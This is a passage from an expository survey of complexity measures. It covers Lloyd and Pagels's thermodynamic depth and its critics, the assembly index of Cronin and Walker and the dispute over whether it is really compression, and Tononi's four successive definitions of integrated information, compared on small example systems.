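Treating A, B and C as a single state gives a depth of zero, because only one history is then possible. Merging just B and C gives a dive of 0.918 bits. Splitting each of the three states into 1,000 equally likely versions that differ in some irrelevant, random detail raises the dive to $\log_2 3000$, or about 11.6 bits. More versions raise it further, so an observer can make the same system arbitrarily deep by choosing suitable states.

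A finer description can also lower the depth. Suppose somebody flips a fair coin a billion times and writes down the results. If the macroscopic state is the latest flip, it gives no information about the other 999,999,999 flips, so the depth is 999,999,999 bits. If the macroscopic state is the whole record so far, the final record contains every earlier one, so the depth is zero.

Lloyd and Pagels got sensible results because of how they chose to describe macroscopic states. A physicist normally describes a gas at equilibrium by its temperature, pressure and volume. These stay the same, so the gas remains in one macroscopic state and has no depth. But if an instrument repeatedly recorded which half of the container a particular molecule was in, with long pauses between readings, the readings would be random, and the same gas would gain about one bit of depth per reading.

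Lloyd and Pagels knew about this danger. They explained how an unfortunate choice of measurements could make even a system at equilibrium quite deep, and they defended particular choices in particular cases but gave no general rule. Crutchfield and Shalizi conclude that the examples came out right because Lloyd and Pagels had picked states that led to the desired result, not because of the formula. Choosing the states that give the smallest depth does not help, since using a single state always gives a depth of zero.

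*A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) points out that thousands of possible sets of states would give thousands of definitions of depth. It adds that no fixed set works for every object, because the states must be at least roughly as complex as the object.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, commented on the proposal in *Nature* the year it appeared. *Complexity Measures* quotes him calling it "one of the remarkably few thrusts in this area which is not conspicuously vacuous". He thought it deserved serious consideration, but according to Crutchfield and Shalizi he also raised concerns related to the choice of states. Researchers have continued to use the measure. In 2012, for example, Francisco Escolano, Edwin Hancock and Miguel Lozano published a version for networks based on heat diffusion. But *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* finds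 no later work that explains how to choose the states in general.

### Causal states as a repair

Crutchfield and Shalizi propose using a process's causal states as its macroscopic states. A causal state is a class of pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. The three-state system's past has no bearing on its future, so it has only one causal state, and its depth and dive both fall to zero.

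They also prove that no other set of states that predicts the future equally well has a smaller dive. As in their proof about memory, the rival states determine the causal states, so a record of the causal states cannot have higher entropy than a record of the rival states. The repair therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of states with a principled one, provided that the states should serve prediction.

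Let $S$ be the current causal state, $S'$ the next one, and $X$ the symbol that the process emits in between. Crutchfield and Shalizi's equations imply that the repaired dive is

$$H(S'\mid S) = h - H(X\mid S,S')$$

The last term is the randomness that does not affect the next causal state. This is all of the randomness for a fair coin, but it may be none of it in other processes. The table compares the two versions, with the observed symbols as the macroscopic states in the original version. All values are in bits.

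| Process | Original dive | Repaired dive | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle of 1,729 steps | 0 | 0 | 10.8 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-state system | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin flip at every second step, 1 in between | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Golden mean process | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.918 |
| Coin in a box that turns over with probability 0.49 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 1 |
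| Logistic map, line at 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic map, line at 0.854 | 0.678 | 0.678 | 2.711 |

(For the last row, Crutchfield and Shalizi give an original dive of 0.811 bits, but that is the entropy of a single reading, not the entropy rate.)

The repair works for pure noise but not for near-noise. The coin in the box is almost perfectly random, yet its repaired dive is almost one bit, the maximum possible for a process with two causal states. Like statistical complexity, the repaired dive drops to zero when the turning probability is exactly 0.5. The repair changes nothing for the golden mean process, because the causal states before and after each symbol determine that symbol. Different instruments still give different values for the logistic map, so choosing causal states does not settle how to observe a system.

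This version keeps the formula for thermodynamic depth and still concerns histories, but it seems fairer to treat it as a new measure that belongs with statistical complexity. It counts only differences between histories that mattered for prediction at the time, whereas Lloyd and Pagels wanted to know how hard an object was to assemble. Calculating it also requires the statistics of an ongoing process, which nobody has for the evolution of a bacterium's metabolism. Its crucial ingredient, causal states, comes from a rival theory that one of the two critics helped to invent. Shalizi himself jokingly calls them "Jim's own patent remedy for complexity" in *Complexity Measures*.

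### Depth as free energy

Lloyd now explains thermodynamic depth in terms of free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. In his interview with The Jim Rutt Show, he describes the depth as the free energy consumed in assembling a system the way it was actually assembled. He adds that the physics of computation shows thermodynamic and logical depth to be essentially the same where they overlap.

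Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of free energy, so a process that irreversibly discards information about its past must use free energy. But a reversible computer discards no information, because its present state always determines its previous one, so it can in principle take any number of steps without using this energy. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, argue that free energy and computing time are still linked because every real computer makes errors. If each step goes wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$, correcting the errors uses up at least about $\varepsilon\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ fresh bits per step, and each bit requires free energy.

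The free energy needed per step therefore depends on the hardware. Suppose a reversible computer needs $10^{12}$ steps to compute the first billion digits of π. With one error per million steps, correcting the errors takes at least about 20 million bits of free energy. With one error per $10^{15}$ steps, the minimum is about a twentieth of a bit. Logical depth counts steps, so it is the same in both cases.

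The original definition agrees with logical depth even less. If the macroscopic states are the complete states of an error-free reversible computer, the present state determines the entire history, so the thermodynamic depth is zero however long the computation takes. Machta's parallel depth, discussed in *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011), is the number of parallel steps needed to simulate a system. He considers it closely related to logical depth but not to thermodynamic depth, which is based on entropy instead of computation.

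Counting the free energy consumed also leads to a problem like that of Grassberger's stone. The history of a burnt forest's ash includes both the forest's growth and the fire, so the ash took more free energy to produce than the trees did. Logical depth avoids ranking the ash above the trees if the ash retains too little evidence of the forest to make a long history plausible.

Bennett had long rejected free energy as a measure of complexity, partly because a vat of nitroglycerine has plenty of it but little organization. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, he also notes that bacterial growth lowers free energy with little change in organized complexity. Lloyd's account concerns the free energy consumed in the past, not the amount an object contains now, so the nitroglycerine example does not directly refute it. Bacterial growth is a more serious problem because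 it keeps consuming free energy without making the culture much more complex.

Reilly and Lloyd offer yet another formulation. They equate thermodynamic depth with negentropy, the difference between a system's maximum entropy and its actual entropy:

$$S_{\max} - S$$

They then describe the free energy used in a computation as proportional to temperature times thermodynamic depth. The formula resembles the 1988 paper's second expression for depth, the difference between a coarse-grained and a fine-grained entropy. Crutchfield and Shalizi accept that this expression is equivalent to the entropy of histories, but only under restrictive conditions.

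Without those conditions, negentropy gives the wrong result for completely ordered systems, which Lloyd and Pagels wanted to be shallow. A billion-bit memory that is certain to contain only ones has an entropy of zero and a maximum entropy of a billion bits, so its negentropy is a billion bits, the highest possible value. Negentropy is a sensible measure of how much memory a physical system can supply for a computation, which is how Reilly and Lloyd use it, but it does not measure whether that memory holds anything complex.

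### Shared authors and shared ideas

Lloyd co-authored both thermodynamic depth and effective complexity, so they are not independent attempts to define the same concept. Effective complexity is also linked to statistical complexity, which Lloyd says he and Gell-Mann learned about from Crutchfield. Lloyd describes thermodynamic depth as closely related to effective complexity and thinks it also fits well with statistical complexity.

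Despite these connections, thermodynamic depth differs from the other measures even for a billion fair coin flips. If each flip is treated as a macroscopic state, the thermodynamic depth is almost a billion bits, while logical depth, effective complexity and statistical complexity are all at or near their lowest values.

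## The assembly index and the dispute over whether it is new

The assembly index depends only on the shortest way an object could have been made, whereas thermodynamic depth depends on how it was actually made, which is usually unknown. The chemist Leroy Cronin, the astrobiologist Sara Walker and their colleagues developed the index to recognize molecules produced by living things, including unfamiliar ones. They call the surrounding framework assembly theory. Their critics say that the index is a known kind of data compression under a new name, so the dispute is about whether it differs from existing measures at all.

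To calculate the index, we start with a set of basic parts. Each step joins two available objects into a new one, which can then be used as often as needed. The assembly index is the smallest number of steps that produces the object. For strings, the basic parts are letters, and joining means writing one piece after another. Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Assembly Spaces*, give the word ABRACADABRA an index of 7:

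1. A + B = AB
2. AB + R = ABR
3. ABR + A = ABRA
4. ABRA + C = ABRAC
5. ABRAC + A = ABRACA
6. ABRACA + D = ABRACAD
7. ABRACAD + ABRA = ABRACADABRA

Joining eleven letters one at a time takes ten steps. Here the second ABRA takes one step instead of four, which saves three.

### Measuring the index of a molecule

For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, and a step joins two fragments by merging atoms of the same element. Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, calculated indices for about 2.5 million known molecules, using an algorithm that gives upper bounds. To estimate the index of a molecule whose structure is unknown, they used tandem mass spectrometry, which isolates one kind of ion, breaks it up and records the masses of the fragments as peaks. A molecule with many different parts should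 produce more peaks than one built from repeated parts. Across more than 100 small molecules and peptides, the number of peaks had a correlation of 0.89 with the calculated index.

Marshall and colleagues then fragmented the most abundant ions in biological and lifeless samples. The biological samples included *E. coli*, yeast, seawater, home-brewed beer and Scotch whisky. The lifeless ones included mineral extracts and the products of Miller–Urey experiments, which make organic molecules by passing sparks through gases. The team analysed some samples without knowing their origin, among them a piece of the Murchison meteorite and biological material about 14 million years old. Only samples containing the products of life gave estimates above about 15. Some of the whisky and a sample of bay sediment stayed below that, so a low value does not rule out life.

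The team also had a theoretical reason to expect a threshold. In their simulations of random joining, a particular molecule with an index between 15 and 20 formed about once in $10^{23}$ tries, or roughly once per mole. Reaction likelihoods in the simulations could vary by a factor of 10,000, but the simulations included no specific chemistry, so the main evidence for a threshold of 15 comes from the samples.

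### Why the number of copies matters

Like Kolmogorov complexity, the assembly index by itself is highest for noise. A string of a billion ones needs at least 30 steps, because each step can at most double the length. 36 steps are enough, because $10^9 = 2^9 \times 5^9$, and doubling a string takes one step while making it five times as long takes three.

A record of a billion coin flips almost certainly needs far more steps, over 20 million. A builder who starts with two digits has at most $i+1$ objects to choose from at step $i$, so there are at most $((t+1)!)^2$ ways to carry out $t$ steps. For 20 million steps, this is a tiny fraction of the $2^{10^9}$ possible strings. About 52 million steps are always enough: 2 million to make every string of up to 20 digits, and 50 million to join the right ones together.

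The digits of π seem to repeat no more than coin flips do, so they should also need tens of millions of steps, even though a short program can print them. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025) defend this kind of result in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*. They imagine a polymer whose units spell out the first 100 digits of $e$. Before life there was no computer to run a short program for those digits, so the polymer would have to form the same way as any random one.

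In their *Nature* paper, Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, accept that the index alone cannot detect selection, by which they mean any process that favours making some objects over others. They combine it with the copy number, the number of identical copies of an object in a sample. Random joining may well produce one very complicated molecule, but it is extremely unlikely to produce the same one repeatedly. They therefore define the assembly $A$ of a sample as

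$$A = \sum_{i} e^{a_i}\,\frac{n_i-1}{N_T}$$

where $a_i$ is the assembly index of the $i$th kind of object, $n_i$ is its copy number, and $N_T$ is the total number of objects. In a sample of a million molecules, 500,000 copies of a molecule with an index of 5 contribute about 74 to $A$. Ten copies of a molecule with an index of 20 contribute about 4,400.

Siebert and colleagues, and Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, replace $n_i-1$ with $n_i$ and leave out objects that occur only once. This doubles the contribution of an object with two copies but makes almost no difference for one with thousands.

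A single record of a billion coin flips contributes nothing to $A$. But if someone copies it once, the two records together have an assembly of at least about $\tfrac12 e^{20{,}000{,}000}$, far more than two copies of a string of a billion ones. The copy number therefore removes noise only when the noise is unique.

This is reasonable if $A$ is meant as evidence of selection, because only some kind of copying would produce the same billion flips twice. But if $A$ is meant as a measure of complexity, this conflicts with Lloyd and Pagels's view that an exact copy should add hardly any complexity, and with Bennett's requirement of slow growth.

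The value of $A$ also depends on what counts as one object. The earlier string, which repeats a block of a million coin flips a thousand times, contributes nothing if it is counted as one object. If it is cut into its thousand blocks, its assembly is $0.999\,e^{a}$, where the block's index $a$ is almost certainly above 30,000. The division into objects is usually obvious for molecules, but it is a choice for strings.

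### Equal values

Much of the criticism comes from Hector Zenil and his collaborators, who claim that the index has the same values as an older measure, ranks objects in the same order, and is no more useful on real data.

*Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2024) points out that a way of assembling a string is also a grammar, a set of rules that each replace one symbol with others. The seven steps for ABRACADABRA are seven such rules when read backwards. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (Masierak, 2026) proves that a string's assembly index equals the number of joining rules in the smallest grammar that produces it. Computer scientists had already studied the search for this grammar as a problem in data compression.

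The equality is exact, with no rescaling or error term. Siebert and colleagues, who include Walker, accept the correspondence, credit Abrahão and colleagues with pointing it out, and use grammar algorithms to find bounds on the index. So the critics are right that, for strings, the quantity is not new. The argument from agreement also gives the index some support, because people working on chemistry and on compression arrived at the same number. But that number measures how little a string repeats itself, which is not what most people mean by complexity.

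The critics also make much broader claims. Abrahão and colleagues say they have proved "full equivalence" between assembly theory and Shannon entropy, and *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (2024) calls the index indistinguishable from popular compression algorithms like ZIP. Kempes and colleagues refute these claims, taken literally, with two short strings, zbzbzc and zzzbbc. Both have the same letter counts, so they have the same single-letter entropy and equally long Huffman codes, which save space by giving common letters shorter codes. But their assembly indices are 4 and 5, respectively.

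The difference between the assembly index and Lempel–Ziv–Welch compression (LZW), a relative of the method in ZIP files, can be much larger. LZW reads a string from left to right and builds a table of pieces. At each step it takes the longest piece in the table that matches what comes next, then adds that piece plus the next character to the table. On a string of ones, the pieces have lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on, so $n$ steps cover $n(n+1)/2$ characters. A billion ones take 44,721 LZW steps but at most 36 joining steps.

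Kempes and colleagues also compare how hard the measures are to compute. LZW, Huffman coding and single-letter entropy take little more time than reading the string. Deciding whether $k$ joining steps are enough to build a string is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that seem to have none. Szymon Łukaszyk objected that their proof allowed only a predefined set of joining steps, but Masierak reached the same conclusion through the smallest grammar. So unless all those problems have fast methods, no fast compression program can calculate the index exactly for every string. Masierak adds that no fast method can get arbitrarily close in every case, though a rough approximation is still possible.

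The index does have a weaker connection with entropy. The counting argument for coin flips extends to other random sources, so a typical string of $n$ digits from a source with entropy rate $h$ needs at least about $hn/(2\log_2 n)$ steps. High entropy therefore implies a high index. But this bound barely constrains the index of highly ordered strings, whose entropy rate is near zero, and LZW and the index differ most on those strings.

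### Equal rankings

The assembly index and LZW also rank some strings in opposite orders, which no rescaling can fix. LZW takes 44,721 steps on a string of a billion ones but fewer than 10,000 on a record of 100,000 coin flips. The assembly index, which counts joining steps, is at most 36 for the ones and almost certainly more than 4,000 for the coin flips.

These two strings differ greatly in length, but the measures also disagree about strings of the same length. Kempes and colleagues compared the index with the LZW-compressed size for 10,000 random rearrangements of aaaaaabbbbbbcccc and found a correlation of only 0.25. But this is a harsh test, because LZW has little chance to build a useful table from sixteen letters. They argue more broadly that correlations across strings of many lengths arise mostly because longer strings score higher on both measures.

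### Equal usefulness on data

Two measures can rank objects differently and still do a particular job equally well. *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, 2024) questions whether the index is a good way to classify molecules as signs of life. Abrahão and colleagues summarize the group's tests as showing that ordinary compression algorithms do as well as the index, or better, on the data used to support it. They also cite an earlier study in which compression and related methods separated organic from inorganic compounds in a set of more than 15,000. That seems easier than detecting life, because lifeless processes also make organic molecules.

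Kempes and colleagues reply that a compressed file's size depends on which of several chemical notations is used to write the molecule down, so the same molecule could fall on either side of a threshold. The index is defined on the molecule's bonds, and estimates from mass spectrometry, infrared spectroscopy and nuclear magnetic resonance agree with one another. These are good reasons to prefer the index as a standard scale, but they don't show that compression classifies samples less accurately. Kempes and colleagues expect the index to make fewer errors because it has a physical basis.

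They also argue that a molecule's size is a poor guide to its complexity. However, the results of Rutter and colleagues suggest that the index depends on size about as much as two older complexity scores do. In a database of 32,603 molecules, the number of bonds accounts for 74% of the variation in the index on a logarithmic scale, compared with 76% for the Bertz score and 67% for the Böttcher score. Rutter and colleagues prefer the index partly because it counts steps, so a value of 40 means a shortest path twice as long as a value of 20. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the index from simpler mass spectra, similar to those that planned missions to Titan and Europa would collect. A fair test of the index's usefulness would compare it with compression on the same living and lifeless samples while holding molecular size constant.

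In the review *Assembly Theory*, the philosopher Jaeger (2024) concludes that the theory has merit but is much less novel than its proponents say and provides no new explanation of evolution or natural selection.

### Minerals above the threshold

Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, challenge the threshold of 15. Assembly theory doesn't assign an index to whole crystals, so they studied molecule-like clusters of atoms that are thought to form before a mineral crystallizes. With the counting method of the 2021 study, the largest clusters in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite have indices of 20 and 21. A newer, exact method usually gives lower values, and gives 18 for both clusters. Hazen and colleagues think the threshold, which came from the older method, should be 13 or 14 with the exact one.

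These values are uncertain because Hazen and colleagues worked out each path by hand and may have missed a shorter one, which would lower the index. Ewingite's structure is also not fully settled, and one possible version needs only 16 steps. Ewingite may need oxygen from photosynthesis to form, but Hazen and colleagues say that ilmajokite forms without any biological influence.

Kempes and colleagues reply that the challenge concerns idealized unit cells, the repeating blocks of a crystal. Defects in real materials prevent anyone from observing identical copies of these cells. But Hazen and colleagues had deliberately chosen separate clusters instead of whole crystals. A better objection is that they assumed, without measuring, that these clusters exist in solution before the minerals form. Mass spectrometry could test whether such solutions contain large numbers of identical clusters with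 high assembly indices.

Siebert and colleagues argue that the threshold of 15 applies only to covalent organic molecules, for which researchers have measured it. They expect minerals and planetary atmospheres to have thresholds of their own, and leave open whether any threshold is universal. This preserves the 2021 result but narrows its scope considerably, because Marshall and colleagues had presented the method as working for any molecule-based life, whatever elements it uses. On the newer view, researchers would have to study lifeless examples of an unfamiliar kind of matter before they could treat a high index in it as evidence of life.

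## Four successive definitions of integrated information, 2004 to 2023

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues have used the name "integrated information" for four different quantities. Their integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's integrated information, Φ, a measure of how far the system as a whole exceeds its parts. In the theory, a higher Φ means more consciousness, and a system with a Φ of zero has none. The theory applies to brains, circuits and anything else with interacting parts, so a definition can be tested even on a very simple device.

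Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, motivated the theory with two comparisons. A photodiode that beeps when a screen lights up has two possible states, so its response carries 1 bit of information. A person who sees the lit screen gains far more information, because they rule out darkness and every frame of every possible film. But a camera sensor made of a million photodiodes has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, and people don't generally consider a camera conscious. Cutting the sensor into separate photodiodes would not change its pictures, whereas cutting the connections between the two halves of a brain seems to split one experience into two. Tononi concluded that a conscious system needs a large repertoire of states and must not break down into independent parts.

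This resembles the requirement that complexity be low for both perfect order and pure noise. A system that always does the same thing has no repertoire, and a collection of unrelated random parts has no unity. The review *Integrated information theory* (2026) calls the combination of repertoire and unity in a network's activity "dynamical complexity."

### 2004: noise on one side of a cut

To calculate the first Φ, we divide a system into two parts, A and B. We replace A's outputs with random noise, so that every pattern is equally likely, and find the mutual information between the noise and B's response. Tononi calls this the effective information from A to B:

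$$\text{EI}(A\to B) = I(A^{\max};B)$$

The noise covers everything A could do to B, including patterns that A would rarely produce by itself. It also ensures that any information A and B share comes from A's influence on B. We then repeat the procedure from B to A and add the two results.

Φ is this sum across the system's weakest link, the cut that minimizes

$$\frac{\text{EI}(A\to B)+\text{EI}(B\to A)}{\min\{H^{\max}(A),\,H^{\max}(B)\}}$$

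The denominator is the largest entropy the smaller side could have. Without it, the weakest link would often be a cut that separates a single element from all the others, because one element can exchange very little information however well connected it is. The denominator only helps to choose the cut, and Φ is the sum before division. A complex, Tononi's term for a subject of experience, is a group of elements that has a positive Φ and does not lie inside a larger group with a higher Φ.

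In computer simulations, networks optimized for Φ reached 74 bits. Each element had its own pattern of connections, and every element could reach every other. A network of three separate modules, each with eight strongly connected elements, broke down into three complexes of 20 bits each. Tononi compared such modular networks to the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but contributes little to consciousness. He attributed its small contribution to its many patches working largely independently.

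### 2008: information about the previous state

The 2004 Φ is a capacity, so a system has a single value regardless of what it is doing. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, wanted a value for each state a system enters. They explained that earlier work had modelled neural systems as random processes with unchanging statistics, which allowed exact results but left out time and changes in activity.

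Their calculation starts by treating all previous states as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each one is given the present state. The resulting drop in entropy is the new effective information. For example, a system might have three AND gates, each of which switches on only if both of the others were on one step earlier. If only the third gate is on now, the previous state must have been the one with only the first two on. That is one state out of eight, so the present state provides 3 bits. If all three gates are off, four previous states are possible and the present state provides only 1 bit.

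The next step compares the whole with its parts. Each part gets its own calculation, in which inputs from the other parts count as noise. If $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the previous and present states of the system, and $m_0^k$ and $m_1^k$ are those of its $k$th part, integrated information is

$$\varphi(x_1) = \sum_{x_0} p(x_0\mid x_1)\,\log_2\frac{p(x_0\mid x_1)}{\prod_k p(m_0^k\mid m_1^k)}$$

φ is the relative entropy between the whole's information about the past and the combined information of its parts. The minimum information partition defines these parts, and it may now divide the system into more than two. A denominator again prevents lopsided cuts from being selected automatically. For $n$ binary elements, φ is at most $n$ bits. The three AND gates reach this limit of 3 bits when only one gate is on.

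The value of φ can depend heavily on what counts as an element. Balduzzi and Tononi describe two units with $2^n$ possible outputs each, where the lower unit copies the upper one. Treated as two indivisible elements, they have a φ of $n$ bits. If each unit instead consists of $n$ binary elements, and each lower element copies the one above it, the device is a set of $n$ unconnected pairs. Each pair has a φ of 1 bit, and the device as a whole has a φ of zero. Balduzzi and Tononi consider the second analysis correct because it uses the elementary components, so finding the correct φ requires knowing which components are elementary.

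### 2014: causes, effects and one-way cuts

The third definition starts from axioms, which its developers regard as self-evident truths about experience. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, turned each axiom into a postulate about physical systems. One axiom is that every experience has definite borders. They inferred from it that complexes cannot overlap, although the earlier definitions had allowed overlap.

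They also required every part of a conscious system both to influence the rest and to respond to it. Their analogy is an employee who transcribes recordings of board meetings but cannot give the board feedback. The board affects him, but he is not part of it. The 2008 definition considered only the past, so it would have counted his knowledge of the meetings.

The new calculation has four stages:

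1. Take each possible group of elements in its present state, and work out how that state constrains the past and future states of every group in the system.
2. Cut each of these links in the way that makes the least difference, and call the size of the difference φ. For the past and the future separately, keep the link with the highest φ. The smaller of these two values is the φ of the group. If it is positive, the group has a "concept".
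3. Collect all the system's concepts into a conceptual structure $C$.
4. Replace the connections from one side of the system to the other with noise, leave the return connections alone, and recalculate the concepts.

Φ is the change in the conceptual structure under the one-way cut that changes it least:

$$\Phi = \min_{\text{one-way cuts}} D(C,\,C_{\text{cut}})$$

The distance $D$ is based on the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another. For probabilities, the work is the amount of probability moved times the number of elements whose state must change. Moving all the probability from 00 to 01 takes 1 unit of work, and moving it to 11 takes 2. Oizumi and colleagues thought that the number of elements that differ should matter to the system itself, but relative entropy does not depend on it. For conceptual structures, the "earth" is the φ of each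 concept, and the φ of a destroyed concept moves to a point that represents no constraint.

A network without feedback always has a Φ of zero on this definition, however complicated it is. To illustrate this, Oizumi and colleagues built a network with feedback that had a Φ of 0.76 and 17 concepts in one of its states, then a larger network without feedback that gave the same outputs for the same inputs over at least four time steps. The second network has a Φ of zero, so they concluded that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is conscious.

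### 2023: a new measure, and Φ as a sum

The fourth definition replaces the earth mover's distance. Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanism Integrated Information*, used a measure that they had introduced a year earlier as the only one to satisfy several of the theory's postulates. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, then rebuilt the whole calculation around it. If a system is in state $s$, its intrinsic information about a possible next state $\bar{s}$ is

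$$\text{ii}(s,\bar{s}) = p(\bar{s}\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(\bar{s}\mid s)}{p(\bar{s})}$$

The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability of $\bar{s}$ above chance. The factor in front reduces the result if the probability is spread over many states. If the present state fixes the next state of one binary unit, the intrinsic information is 1 ibit. If we add a second unit that behaves like a fair coin, every possible next state of the pair has a probability of at most one half, and the intrinsic information falls to 0.5 ibits. A second coin reduces it to 0.25 ibits. Relative entropy would stay at 1 bit in all three cases.

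Three conditions single out this way of comparing probabilities, much as an extra condition singled out Shannon's formula for entropy. The measure must be zero only when the system makes no difference, must rise when the system grows without noise and fall when only noise is added, and must concern one specific state instead of an average over states. The result applies strictly only to effects. For causes, Albantakis and colleagues use a modified formula that has the same form but is not strictly the same measure.

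The first stage of the calculation identifies complexes. It selects the cause state and the effect state with the highest intrinsic information, and then finds how much of that information the system loses when noise replaces some of its connections. On the effect side, with $\theta$ as the cut and $s'$ as the selected effect state, the loss is

$$\varphi_e = p(s'\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s)}{p^{\theta}(s'\mid s)}$$

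and any negative value counts as zero. The smaller of the losses on the cause side and the effect side, across the minimum partition, is the system's $\varphi_s$. The minimum partition is the cut with the smallest loss relative to the number of possible connections it affects. Among overlapping groups of units, the one with the highest $\varphi_s$ is the complex.

The second stage measures how much consciousness the complex has. It assigns each group of units inside the complex a cause, an effect and a value $\varphi_d$. A group with a positive value is a "distinction", roughly what the 2014 paper called a concept, provided its cause and effect match those of the whole complex. Distinctions whose causes or effects involve the same units in the same states form "relations", each with its own value $\varphi_r$. Φ is now the total:

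$$\Phi = \sum \varphi_d + \sum \varphi_r$$

In 2014, Φ was the loss from a single cut, and it was used both to pick out the complex and to measure its consciousness. The 2023 definition uses $\varphi_s$ to pick out the complex and a sum, the new Φ, to measure its consciousness. An appendix to the preprint, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), explains that the 2014 Φ captured only the concepts affected by the weakest cut, whereas the new Φ includes everything in the structure. The sum can have very many terms, because a system of $n$ units has up to $2^{(2^n-1)}-1$ relations, which is 7 for two units and more than two billion for five.

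A later paper, *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, follows the 2023 definition of $\varphi_s$ up to its last step and then adds a term for "intrinsic differentiation", the extent to which a system provides its own repertoire of possible states. The 2026 review still treats the 2023 version as current.

### A pair in which B copies A

A system of two binary elements, A and B, is enough to distinguish the four definitions. At each step, B takes the state that A had one step earlier. B does not affect A, whose state depends only on outside influences.

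Under the 2004 definition, random noise in A determines B's next state, so the effective information from A to B is 1 bit. Noise in B has no effect on A, so the effective information from B to A is zero. The pair can be cut in only one way, so Φ is 1 bit. One of Tononi's own examples confirms that one-way influence was enough for a positive Φ in 2004. He gave a Φ of 10 bits to a chain of four elements in which each affects only the next, and counted the chain as a single complex.

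On the 2008 definition, the pair has four equally likely previous states. B's present state reveals A's previous state but not B's own, so two possibilities remain and the effective information is 1 bit. Considered separately, neither element reveals anything about its past, because B's only input then counts as noise. The pair's φ is therefore 1 bit. Balduzzi and Tononi give the same value for such a pair, an AND gate and an element that copies it. They also attached a copier to each of three AND gates and found that the system of six had a φ of zero, because the copies added nothing to the gates' information. The idea that a passive copy adds nothing was already present in 2008, but it did not apply to a copying pair alone.

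Under the 2014 definition, Φ is zero because replacing the connections from B to A with noise changes nothing, as no such connections exist. The pair also has no concept, since A has no cause within it and B has no effect within it. Oizumi and colleagues use almost the same device, a light detector that switches an output on and off, as an example of an unconscious system.

The 2023 definition also gives zero. Albantakis and colleagues defined the minimum partition so that $\varphi_s$ is zero unless every unit can reach every other by following the connections in their direction. *System Integrated Information*, which sets out the first stage of this calculation, explains that the cuts are directional because the rest of the system must both affect each part and be affected by it. The pair is not a complex, so it has no Φ.

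The next table adds a second pair, in which A and B copy each other. Its 2014 value comes from Oizumi and colleagues' "minimally conscious photodiode", whose two elements copy each other under suitable lighting. The other values follow from the formulas.

| Definition | B copies A | A and B copy each other |
|---|---|---|
| 2004, Φ | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 2008, φ | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 2014, Φ | 0 | 1 |
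| 2023, $\varphi_s$ | 0 | 2 ibits |
| 2023, Φ | none (not a complex) | 4 ibits |

The 4 ibits come from one distinction for each element and one relation between the cause and the effect of each distinction, with every distinction and relation contributing 1 ibit.

A difference in scale could explain why the numbers in the last column vary, but not those in the middle column. Two unconnected elements have no integrated information on any of the definitions, and no rescaling can keep their score at zero while raising another pair's score from zero to a positive value. The first two definitions measure influence across a cut in either direction, and the last two require influence in both. The definitions can also rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose that A and B are indivisible elements with 1,024 states each and that B copies A. This pair scores 10 bits on the first two definitions, well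 above the two binary elements that copy each other, but zero on the last two, below the binary pair.

The preprint's appendix understates this change by describing the 2004 version, like the 2014 one, as requiring both causes and effects. But the 2004 formula adds the two directions together, so one of them can be zero. For example, the first element in Tononi's chain has no cause inside the chain.

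### Aaronson's grid

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that a high Φ cannot be enough for consciousness. His formula for Φ was close to the 2004 definition and added the effects of each side of a cut on the other. His example system stores a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and $p-1$, where $p$ is a large prime. It updates the list by multiplying it by a Vandermonde matrix, which amounts to evaluating a polynomial at $n$ points. Error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs use this kind of operation because it makes every group of outputs depend on every group of inputs as strongly as possible.

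For any cut into parts A and B, the formula gives

$$\text{EI}(A\to B)+\text{EI}(B\to A) = 2\min\{|A|,|B|\}\,\log_2 p$$

Dividing by the size of the smaller part gives $2\log_2 p$ for every cut, so all cuts tie for the weakest link. Before division, the sum ranges from $2\log_2 p$ for a cut that isolates one number to $n\log_2 p$ for a cut into equal halves. Aaronson could find no rule for choosing among tied cuts and concluded that Φ was undefined for this system.

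Aaronson then changed the matrix to use only half of the original rows, each twice. This makes the outputs less interdependent but creates a unique weakest cut, through the middle, and gives a Φ of $(n/2)\log_2 p$. With $n=10^{14}$, which he thought existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. A large network of simple XOR gates, each connected to only a few others, can also have a very large Φ if its connections spread information widely.

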